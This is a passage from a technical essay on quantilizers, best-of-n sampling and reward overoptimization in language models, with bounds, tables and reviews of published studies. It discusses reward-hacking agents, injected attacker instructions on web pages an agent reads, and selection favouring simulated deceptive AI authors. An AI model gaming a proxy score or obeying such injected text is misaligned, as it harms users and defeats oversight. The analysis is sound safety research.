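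The risk multiplier grows for the same reason. Selection among $n$ candidates can make a block at most $n$ times as likely, given the text before it. Over $B$ blocks, these factors multiply:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)} = \prod_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}{D(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})} \;\le\; n^B.$$

The limit is 1,024 with ten blocks of two candidates, compared with 2 for best-of-2 over whole answers. It is about 4.3 billion with 16 blocks of four candidates, as in the 256-token comparison.

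Most of this increase does not show up in the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of blockwise best-of-n is at most the expected number of blocks times $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For ten blocks with two candidates each, this bound is 1.93 nats, close to the 1.89 nats of best-of-17. The blockwise method therefore looks similar to best-of-17 in score and divergence and takes less compute, but its risk multiplier is about 60 times as large. For 16 blocks with four candidates each, the bound is 10.2 nats. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because models beyond that show significant signs of overfitting to the reward.

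The larger multiplier matters more when the harm comes from a combination of blocks than when it is in one block. If the harm is a single dangerous sentence that is equally unlikely after any beginning, four candidates per block make it at most about four times as likely. Suppose instead that the harm is a plan with ten steps, one per block, and that the base model takes each next step with probability 1/4. A single draw completes the plan about one time in a million. If the prefix scorer always ranks the next step highest, selection among four candidates takes each step with probability 68% and completes the plan 2.2% of the time. Best-of-4 over whole answers needs about as much sampling and completes the plan at most 0.0004% of the time. Taylor described this problem for an agent that quantilizes each small choice separately.

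A builder can limit the total risk multiplier by giving each block a share of it. For a total of 100 over ten blocks, each block may have a multiplier of $100^{1/10}$, or 1.58, which means picking at random from the top 63% of candidates. In the model with normally distributed block scores, this raises the average total score by 1.89 standard deviations and takes only as much compute as generating 1.6 answers, if the builder knows the threshold for each block. A quantilizer over whole answers needs 13 draws for the same average score, but its risk multiplier is 13 instead of 100. Blockwise quantilization is therefore a reasonable choice when compute is expensive and the base distribution is safe enough to allow the larger multiplier. It also requires an accurate prefix scorer and a good estimate of each threshold, and estimating the thresholds from pilot draws could use up the compute saved.

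*Sequential Monte Carlo*, a family of statistical methods, also selects during generation. A system extends $N$ partial answers side by side, replaces weak ones with copies of promising ones after each block, and finally returns one of the $N$ answers. This takes about as much computation as generating $N$ complete answers, plus the computation needed to score the partial ones.

If one partial answer can fill all $N$ places after each block, the limit on the density ratio is again $N^B$. Developers can choose the copying weights so that the output approaches a KL-regularized policy as $N$ grows. The risk multiplier then approaches that policy's largest density ratio, which may be much lower than $N^B$ or unbounded. Speculative rejection avoids this problem because it halts drafts without copying them. Copies of the same partial answer share their beginning, so their completions are not independent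 draws.

### Training a model to imitate the selection

A provider that answers many questions can pay for selection during training instead of each time it answers a question. It generates a set of selected answers, trains a student model to produce similar ones, and then draws once from the student for each question. At the earlier price of one cent per draw, 100,000 training examples from a 0.01-quantilizer cost \$100,000, excluding the cost of scoring and training. Each answer from a student of the same size then costs one cent instead of \$1. Carey used a related shortcut, training quantilizers on top-scoring demonstrations.

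BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, trains a student $\pi$ to match the output distribution of best-of-N, $\pi_{\text{BoN}}$. It minimizes a weighted sum of two KL divergences,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{BoN}}),$$

which statisticians call a Jeffreys divergence. The first term is large if the student rarely gives answers that best-of-N gives often, and training on best-of-N outputs reduces it. The second is large if the student gives answers that best-of-N rarely gives. Reinforcement learning reduces this term, with the logarithm of an answer's estimated rank as the reward. In experiments on summarizing news articles, an equal mix of the two terms brought both divergences down, while training on either term alone neglected the other.

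Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's variational best-of-n has the same aim. According to Sessa and colleagues, it minimizes only the second divergence and doesn't repeat the process in rounds.

BOND reaches a large $N$ with few draws by repeating best-of-2 training. The student first learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from the original model, then best-of-2 sampling from the resulting model, and so on. In the summarization experiments, students trained to imitate a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving, whereas the repeated version kept raising its score. The practical version, J-BOND, needs one draw from the student and two from a slowly updated copy of it for each training prompt. On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at any of four penalty strengths. Sessa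 and colleagues also report that J-BOND was used to fine-tune several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1.

Because best-of-N applied to best-of-N is best-of-$N^2$, $M$ perfect rounds of best-of-N amount to best-of-$N^M$. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

draws, and the risk multiplier is just as large. Sampling the best of a million answers directly would cost about \$10,000, but the student's answer still costs one cent. Once the provider has trained the student, the price of an answer no longer indicates how much selection produced it.

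KL divergence is again a poor indicator of risk. Each perfect round of best-of-2 doubles the risk multiplier but eventually adds only $\ln 2$ (0.69) nats of divergence. Sessa and colleagues describe J-BOND's steady, linear increase in divergence as a sign of stable training, but if the rounds were perfect, the risk multiplier would be growing exponentially. The moving copy in their main Gemma experiments is roughly equivalent to a new starting point every 50 steps, so 1,000 steps would complete twenty rounds and reach best-of-1,048,576. Real rounds are imperfect, and the student probably falls well short of this.

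Imperfect training also removes the safety guarantee a perfect student would have. Consider a harmful output with a base probability of one in a million, which best-of-100 returns at most 0.01% of the time. A student can have an equally weighted Jeffreys divergence of only 0.01 from best-of-100 and still return that output 0.5% of the time, about 5,000 times as often as the base model. Training might instead make the output rarer, but a small average loss doesn't establish which has happened. Sampling is unlikely to reveal an increase either. Sessa and colleagues used 32 samples per prompt to estimate the divergences in their summarization experiments, and 32 samples would miss an output that appears 0.5% of the time in 85% of cases.

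A provider that has both models can restore the bound with an extra check. A language model can compute the probability of a finished text, so the provider can compare $\pi(y)$ with $D(y)$ for each answer $y$ that the student writes. It accepts the answer with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{M\,D(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

and otherwise returns one fresh draw from the base model. Accepted student answers fall in a harmful set $S$ with probability at most $M\,D(S)$, and the fallback adds at most $D(S)$, so the risk multiplier is at most $M+1$. This works whatever errors the training made, provided the computed probabilities match the ones that the models actually sample from.

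The check requires generating at most two answers and running the base model once over the student's text. With $M = 99$, it would accept nearly every answer from a student that perfectly imitates best-of-100. It would reject about 999 in 1,000 answers from a student that perfectly imitates best-of-1,048,576, so a provider using that student would mostly return draws from the base model.

The check doesn't require the student to have learned from best-of-n, so it could also cover a model prompted to write like a more capable author. In the table below, "kept" means the number of drafts or draws still limits the density ratio, and "weakened" means a limit remains but can grow exponentially with the number of blocks.

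| Method | Extra information | Compute | Limit on the density ratio | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative rejection | Scores of unfinished drafts | One GPU instead of 16 to 32 in the best case that Sun and colleagues report | Number of drafts started | Kept |
| Dividing draws among prompts | Estimated score distribution for each prompt | Competitive with budgets 20% larger, according to Raman and colleagues | Average number of draws on that prompt | Kept |
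| Stopping at a good enough answer | Score threshold | Over 22% faster for Rho and Lee; at most half the draws saved when the score is the rank | Average number of draws, counted per question | Kept |
| Blockwise best-of-n | Prefix scores | Up to ten times fewer candidates, according to Mudgal and colleagues | $n^B$ | Weakened |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Weights for partial answers | About $N$ complete answers, plus scoring | $N^B$, or lower with suitable weights | Weakened |
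| Training a student on best-of-N | Training on selected answers | One draw per answer after training | $N^M$ after $M$ perfect rounds, none if training is imperfect | Lost |
| Student with a probability check | Probabilities under both models | At most two generated answers and one base-model pass | $M+1$, where $M$ is the chosen cap | Restored |

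## What more draws do when the proxy score is wrong

Extra draws improve an answer only while a higher proxy score still means higher true quality. Past that point, best-of-n sampling stops improving or gets worse, because errors in the score increasingly determine which response is selected. Lowering $q$ has the same effect on a quantilizer, but taking extra draws at a fixed $q$ does not.

### Wasted draws and harmful draws

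With some proxy errors, more draws only waste computation. Suppose a set of tests passes one program in 20, and a fifth of the passing programs have a bug that the tests miss. The best of 100 draws then works about 80% of the time. Using 1,000 draws takes ten times as much computation, but the figure stays at about 80% because the tests give the same score to every program that passes, faulty or not.

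Independent, normally distributed errors are almost as mild. If they vary as much as true value does, more draws still raise true value, but on average only half as much as they raise the score. The best of 100 draws has an average score 3.55 standard deviations of true value above the mean, while its true value averages 1.77 above.

Quality falls when a few responses combine a very high score with a very low true value. Heavy-tailed errors, which can make a KL limit ineffective, are one source of such responses. In this example, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score is correct for all but one response in 10,000. The exceptions score 10 but have a true value of $-10$. The proxy therefore overstates the value of each exception by 20, and the average value of the base distribution by 0.002.

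| Draws $n$ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Average hidden cost | Bound on hidden cost ($0.002\,n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 2.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 1.98 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 7.74 | −4.90 | 12.6 | 20.0 |

True value peaks at about 250 draws, but the proxy score keeps rising, so a builder who monitors only the score sees steady improvement. Hidden cost stays close to its bound until batches often contain more than one bad response.

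If the builder picks at random from the top 100 of 10,000 draws, bad responses make up 1% of the answers instead of 63%, and the average true value is about 2.54, higher than best-of-n achieves with any number of draws. Picking from the top 10,000 of a million draws would give almost the same result. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.0001$ would return only bad responses.

### The measured rise and fall

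Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them.

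For best-of-n, the gold score relative to the base model fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy reward model. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10 nats.

The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so the curve falls slowly as $n$ increases. If the peak were at $n = 100$, best-of-10,000 would keep 74% of the peak improvement, and the average wouldn't drop back to the base model's level until about 5 million draws.

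Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lost gain to noise, which lowers $a$, and most of the decline to failures outside the reward model's training data, which raise $b$. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$. Increasing the base model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters improved its initial answers but barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

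Reinforcement learning followed a different curve from best-of-n sampling and needed far more KL divergence to reach its peak. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

More recent experiments show that the decline depends heavily on the reward model. Aminian and colleagues generated answers with the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-2, using prompts from a dataset that targets safety weaknesses, and had another language model judge how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n answers became less harmless at large $n$, up to 256. Soft best-of-n reduced this decline, and they report no decline with a stronger reward model.

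Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy they looked for the best $n$ up to 8,192, using 128 new prompts. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln m}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while $\sqrt m$ explained 80.3%. A plain logarithm of $m$ explained 99.0%, so we can't tell from the smallest proxy whether it or $\sqrt{\ln m}$ is right.

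They also derive a limit. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \ln(1+2pm)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from the fact that $m$ comparisons involve at most $2m$ responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other response. With 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pm = 1{,}000$), the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations. The KL term stops being the tighter limit at 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 5,400 draws. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to 4.9 standard deviations.

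In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, selecting for a proxy score, however strongly, never lowers average true value if the score is the best estimate the data allow. Selection beyond the limit then brings no benefit but does no harm. The declines in the other experiments must come from reward models that are less accurate than this best estimate.

All of these studies measure average quality as scored by another model. The 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each give about a million responses, so a one-in-a-million harmful output would turn up about once and hardly affect the average. A harm that the gold model also misses wouldn't appear in the curve.

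### How errors in the score limit best-of-n

Neither fitted curve guarantees how well a method will do on a new prompt. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* derives guarantees from the average size of the score's errors. In its *sample-and-evaluate* framework, a method can draw responses from the base distribution and see each response's base probability and proxy score. The number of draws measures the cost. True value $V$ and proxy score $U$ both lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the typical error $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error under the base distribution:

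$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_D\big[(U - V)^2\big].$$

The paper compares each method with a *comparator policy* $\pi^*$, which is any policy the builder would like to match. The method's *regret* is how far its expected true value falls below the comparator's. The *coverage coefficient* is the comparator's average density ratio over its own outputs:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a)}{D(a)}\right].$$

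If a base model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the comparator returns only those correct answers in their original proportions, then the coverage is $C = 10$. The same average is $1/q$ for a quantilizer and $n^2/(2n-1)$, or slightly more than $n/2$, for best-of-n. Coverage weights outputs with very large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does.

Coverage determines how far selection can magnify errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy $\pi$ with coverage $C$ satisfies

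$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|U-V| = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}\,|U-V|\right] \le \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

For a 0.01-quantilizer and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average error is at most 0.1. If we knew only that the average size of the errors was 0.01, the bound would be 1, as in Taylor's second reading of the quantilizer bound. The limit on squared error gives a tighter bound because it restricts how large a rare error can be.

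No amount of computation removes the problem. For any method and any coverage level $C \ge 16$, the paper constructs a case in which regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. In that case, the method can't distinguish true quality from error because only the proxy score is available.

Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. Leaving out constant factors, and provided that $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, its regret is at most

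$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term falls as more draws make it likelier that the batch contains a good response. The second rises as the winner becomes likelier to have a large error. The two balance at a critical number of draws of about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For a rough illustration, let $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignore logarithms and constants. The critical number of draws is then 100, and regret at that number is about 0.1. The lower limit on regret for any method is of order $\sqrt{10}\times 0.01$, or about 0.03. At 10,000 draws, the error term reaches 1, which is the whole range of the score.

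The paper proves that a tighter analysis could not remove this weakness. On some problems, even with the best choice of $n$, regret shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. A builder also rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$ for a particular prompt, so the critical number is hard to find.

Best-of-n does better if the comparator's largest density ratio is not much greater than its average. The two are equal when the comparator returns only correct answers in their original proportions, because every correct answer then has the same ratio. In that case, about $C\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ draws, or 46 in the illustration, bring regret down to the order of the lower limit, up to a logarithmic factor.

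Aminian and colleagues give a different bound, which does not grow with $n$. It is the largest error on any response times a factor that includes $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the base probability of the top-scoring responses. If $p$ is one in a million, that factor is at least 1,000, and the bound is useful only if every response has an error below 0.001. Long answers usually have far smaller probabilities, so this bound gives little reason to think that drawing without limit is safe.

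### A rising weight instead of a step

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also proposes a method that avoids a critical number of draws, called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, $\frac{\beta}{2}(C-1)$, where $C$ is now the coverage of the method's own policy. The optimal policy has the density ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{U(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

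with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below $\lambda$ get no probability, and above it the ratio rises in a straight line. The method samples from this policy as follows:

1. Draw $n$ responses from the base model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0,(U-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the batch.
3. Use rejection sampling with these weights on up to $n$ fresh draws, taking $(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$ as the largest possible weight. If it accepts none of them, return one more draw from the base model.

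Like a quantilizer, the exact policy caps the density ratio. The weights must average 1 under the base distribution, so $\lambda$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_D[U]-\beta$ and no ratio can exceed $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. A good approximation takes about $R_{\max}/\beta$ draws, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the cap is 11, whereas a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ can allow ratios near $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the batch in step 2 gives too high a $\lambda$, the actual ratio can exceed the cap, but the limit on fresh draws still bounds it.

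The next table compares three methods with a risk multiplier of 100, using a response's rank in the base distribution as the proxy score.

| | 0.01-quantilizer | Chi-squared policy, $\beta = 0.0002$ | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 100 above rank 0.99 | Rises from 0 at rank 0.98 to 100 at the top | $100\,u^{99}$ at rank $u$ |
| Average rank | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Outputs from the top 1% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
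| Coverage | 100 | 66.7 | 50.3 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 4.61 | 4.11 | 3.62 |
| Average draws, if the threshold or $\lambda$ is known | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The quantilizer has the highest average rank, as the optimality theorem requires. But if the designer compares methods at equal coverage instead, the chi-squared policy does better. With a coverage of 100, its average rank is 0.9956, although its risk multiplier is 150.

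The better shape depends on what the designer knows about the errors. Taylor proved that the step gives the best guarantee if the designer knows only the average hidden cost. If the designer knows the mean squared error, the guaranteed true value is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and the straight line is better. A small measured $\varepsilon$ is hard to trust when a harm is rare and almost unlimited in size, because the test sample may contain no example of it.

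Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$ reduces the regret of InferenceTimePessimism to the order of the lower limit, $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. In the earlier illustration, this takes about 316 draws for a regret of about 0.03, compared with 100 draws and 0.1 for best-of-n. For a fixed $\beta$, adding draws never lowers the true value below the guaranteed level. The builder still has to choose $\beta$ without knowing $C$ or $\varepsilon$, but no longer has to limit draws to limit errors.

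The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from these. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy with a budget of $2^{13}$ (8,192) draws, relative to a single draw from the base model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 0.87 ± 0.94 |
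| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 5.61 ± 0.92 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 12.03 ± 0.90 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.12 ± 0.96 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-n first raised accuracy and then lowered it, so that answers were less accurate with 8,192 draws than with one. InferenceTimePessimism prevented this loss, but with the two largest reward models it did no better than best-of-n. The paper attributes this lack of improvement to GSM8K answers being either right or wrong, a case in which the theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible.

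The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws. A smaller $n$ would have avoided some of the loss with OASST. In the runs that varied the number of draws, they returned best-of-n's answer whenever InferenceTimePessimism accepted none of its draws. That fallback removes the cap on the density ratio, so only the number of draws limits the ratio.

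### When a quantilizer has the best guarantee

The chi-squared guarantee requires a limit on squared error, and Taylor's requires that hidden cost is never negative. Carey examined what happens if the proxy score can also miss benefits. Let $I(a) = V(a) - U(a)$ be the *unmeasured value* of an action, which is negative for a hidden cost and positive for a hidden benefit. The designer knows that the average of $I$ under the base distribution is at least $-k$. The best strategy then depends on how $I(a)$ is bounded for individual actions.

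| Limit on unmeasured value | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most $b$ | Quantilizer with a suitable $q$ | $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$ |
| At least $-L$, with no upper limit | Optimization or imitation | The larger of $\max U - L$ and $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |
| None | Imitation | $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |

The guarantee in the first row follows from the original bound. The quantity $b - I$ is never negative and averages at most $k+b$, so a quantilizer raises that average to at most $(k+b)/q$. When $b = 0$, this is Taylor's result. Even a modest $b$ lowers the guarantee substantially. In the example of the ten trading plans, the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 31 if $b = 0$ but only 11 if $b = 5$, less than the 16 that imitation guarantees. With $b = 5$, the best quantile is 0.45, which guarantees 21.

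When losses have a limit but benefits don't, a large hidden benefit on one action can offset hidden costs on many others. The base distribution's average is then a poor guide to the actions that a quantilizer keeps. An optimizer, by contrast, gets the highest proxy score and loses at most $L$. In the trading example, the highest score is 100, so optimization guarantees 50 when $L = 50$ but only 10 when $L = 90$, which is less than imitation's 16. Carey states the theorem as if no strategy could beat either guarantee, but his proof supports only the weaker claim that none can beat the larger one.

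If unmeasured value has no limit in either direction, any departure from the base distribution can be ruinous. Suppose that plan C has a hidden harm of 1,000 and plan F a hidden benefit of 300. Human traders choose C 3% of the time and F 10% of the time, so the two average to zero. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses C 30% of the time and never chooses F, for an average loss of 300. If the harm and benefit were both a million times larger, the traders' average would still be zero, but the quantilizer's loss would be a million times larger.

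Restricting scores to a fixed range doesn't solve this problem for language models. If $U$ and $V$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $b$ could be as high as 1, which would make the last term of the guarantee 99 for a 0.01-quantilizer. A useful guarantee needs a small limit on how much the score can underestimate an answer, or a limit on the average size of its errors.

### Three tests with imitation-trained quantilizers

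Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the proxy reward differed from the true one.

| Environment | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position towards the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
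| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

He ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept a top fraction between 50% and 1%, and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves. He compared this network with a baseline imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with optimizers, which were reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy reward.

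In all three environments, the optimizers earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation, while the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied to Video Pinball alone, because its unmeasured value could only be negative.

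Small samples may explain part of this. The top 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games of pinball, which is very little for training a network to play. In Hopper, the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations. Discarding demonstrations also wastes more time than discarding draws from a language model, because demonstrations take people far longer to produce.

The networks also only approximated quantilizers, so the exact $1/q$ safety bound didn't apply to them. They learned from a sample of the base distribution and could make moves that no demonstration contained. In Hopper, the agent averaged the predicted movement at each joint instead of sampling from the network's predictions, so it could combine movements in a way that no player had. The experiments show that copying high-scoring demonstrations can avoid some failures of direct optimization, but they don't test the bound.

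## Whether a trained language model can be the trusted base distribution

A quantilizer's safety bound applies to the distribution it samples from, which so far has also been the trusted distribution. If a language model stands in for careful people, the quantilizer samples from the model's distribution instead of theirs. A small difference between the two can account for most of the risk, because selection can multiply it by $1/q$.

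### Small imitation errors

Let $T$ be the trusted source, such as a group of careful experts, and let $D$ be a model that imitates them. The *total variation distance* $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $T$ and $D$ give to any set of outputs. If the experts produce a harmful output with probability $h$, the model does so with probability at most $h+\delta$. A quantilizer over the model then returns a harmful output with probability at most

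$$\frac{h+\delta}{q}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$, imitation error can add up to 10 percentage points to the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the experts cause harm once in a million answers. A 0.01-quantilizer that sampled from the experts would return a harmful answer at most 0.01% of the time, but one that samples from the model could do so up to 10.01% of the time. The worst case occurs if the model's errors are all harmful and all score in the top 1%.

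The size of the harm matters too. If no output has a hidden cost above $c_{\max}$, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[c] + \delta\,c_{\max}}{q}.$$

In the trading example, suppose that one in 1,000 draws from a model is a plan that no human trader would use, with a hidden cost of a million. The average hidden cost rises from 4 to about 1,004, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer rises from 40 to about 10,040. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn replies that he doubts there are useful limits. A known average would be enough if the model copied the trusted source exactly, but the commenter is right about imperfect copies, because the trusted source's average doesn't account for outputs that the source never produces.

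Developers usually judge imitation by prediction loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to human text it hasn't seen. The excess over the lowest achievable loss is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,D)$. Suppose a model copies the experts 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes something harmful. Its excess loss is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats per answer, which is a millionth of a nat per token for a 1,000-token answer. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on human text precisely enough to detect such a small excess. The test text comes from the experts and contains almost no harmful answers, so the model's harmful answers raise the loss only by slightly reducing the probability it gives to everything else.

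The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that two policies can both be close to a model in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the model takes it with a tiny probability. A policy that behaves exactly like the model then has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

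A stronger condition would restore the bound. If no output is more than $M$ times as likely under the model as under the trusted source, so that $D(a) \le M\,T(a)$ for every $a$, then the quantilizer returns a harmful output with probability at most $Mh/q$. With $M = 2$, the probability of the one-in-a-million harm is at most 0.02%. But the cap has to hold for complete answers, and small errors in token probabilities compound. If the model can make each token 1% too likely, a 1,000-token answer can become 21,000 times too likely. Keeping $M$ at 2 allows an excess of only 0.07% per token. A developer also can't check the cap directly, because no one knows the probability that human experts would write a given answer. A more practical option is to measure the model's own harm rate, which takes many samples if the rate is low.

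### What a deployed model samples from

Even a model that matched the distribution of its training text perfectly wouldn't reproduce only careful human behaviour, because the text includes bad advice, fraud, jokes, and fiction in which villains and rogue machines make plans. If one answer in 1,000 continues text of that sort, $\delta$ can already be 0.001.

Post-training changes the distribution again. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, so it may well lower the harm rate on the kinds of request they anticipated. But it can also raise the probability of rare outputs that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a KL-regularized policy 3.6 nats from its base model raised the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to 1.9%. If a builder then runs a 0.01-quantilizer over that policy with the same reward model,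 it returns a harmful output every time, because the harmful outputs have the highest scores and fill the entire top 1%.

Sampling settings also change the base distribution. *Temperature* raises each token's probability to a power and rescales the result. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes 69–31, and a 90–10 split becomes 98.8–1.2. At a temperature near zero, nearly all draws are the same, so a quantilizer has nothing to select from. Truncation removes the least likely tokens at each step. If it removes up to 10% of the probability each time, the remaining tokens become up to 1.11 times as likely, and a 100-token answer can become up to 38,000 times as likely. These settings often make outputs less strange, but they can also make a harmful answer more likely if each of its words is likely. A harm rate measured at one setting therefore doesn't apply at another.

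Each prompt also defines its own base distribution. For an agent that browses the web, the prompt includes pages that other people wrote, and one of them may contain an attacker's instructions. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it multiplies the model's harm rate with those instructions in the prompt. If half of all draws follow them, even a 0.5-quantilizer has no useful bound.

### Simulated authors nobody meant to trust

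Jermyn objects in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the model may imitate someone other than the person the prompt intends. A prompt can ask for a good person's plan, but someone who merely thinks of himself as good also fits that description. Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the plans but adds risks. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. A stronger prompt, like a smaller $q$, may also favour a simulated deceptive AI over a simulated human expert.

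As a made-up example, suppose that one in 10,000 of the authors the model can imitate is a deceptive AI. Half of these AIs write at the requested level of skill, compared with one in 1,000 of the human authors. If the model treats the prompt as evidence about who is writing, the share of deceptive AIs rises from 0.01% to 4.8%. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer over the prompted model is ten times this share, or 48%.

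The prompt acts here much like a quantilizer. Selecting a group of outputs with total probability $p$ can multiply the probability of any of them by at most $1/p$, and in the example $p$ is about 0.001. A single sentence in a prompt can select as strongly as 1,000 draws do, but it needs only one draw and nobody sees the value of $p$, whereas a builder who makes 1,000 draws knows how strong the selection was.

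The commenter seems right to reply that quantilizers are only meant to be safer than maximizers. A maximizer that can reach the deceptive AI's plan will always choose it if it scores highest, and a quantilizer usually won't. But someone who already has a good language model might hope for more than this. For that person, a single draw from the model has the lowest risk bound, and quantilizing gives up some of that safety for a better proxy score.

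Another commenter suggests raising the standard gradually. The builder keeps asking for the work of a "pretty good" biologist but trains the model on its own outputs, so that the work it produces for this request gradually improves. Jermyn thinks this is better than asking directly for superhuman work, but he doesn't find it very comforting because there may be a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model.

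### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues make a related argument that doesn't depend on bad training text. They consider an ideal imitator that has observed trusted people but is still uncertain about what those people would do in a new situation. It therefore gives some probability to behaviour that they would never show, which an optimizer can exploit.

Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can run exactly. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to email the White House for the first time. The proof then goes as follows:

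1. For every program that predicts the trusted people, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the proxy score.
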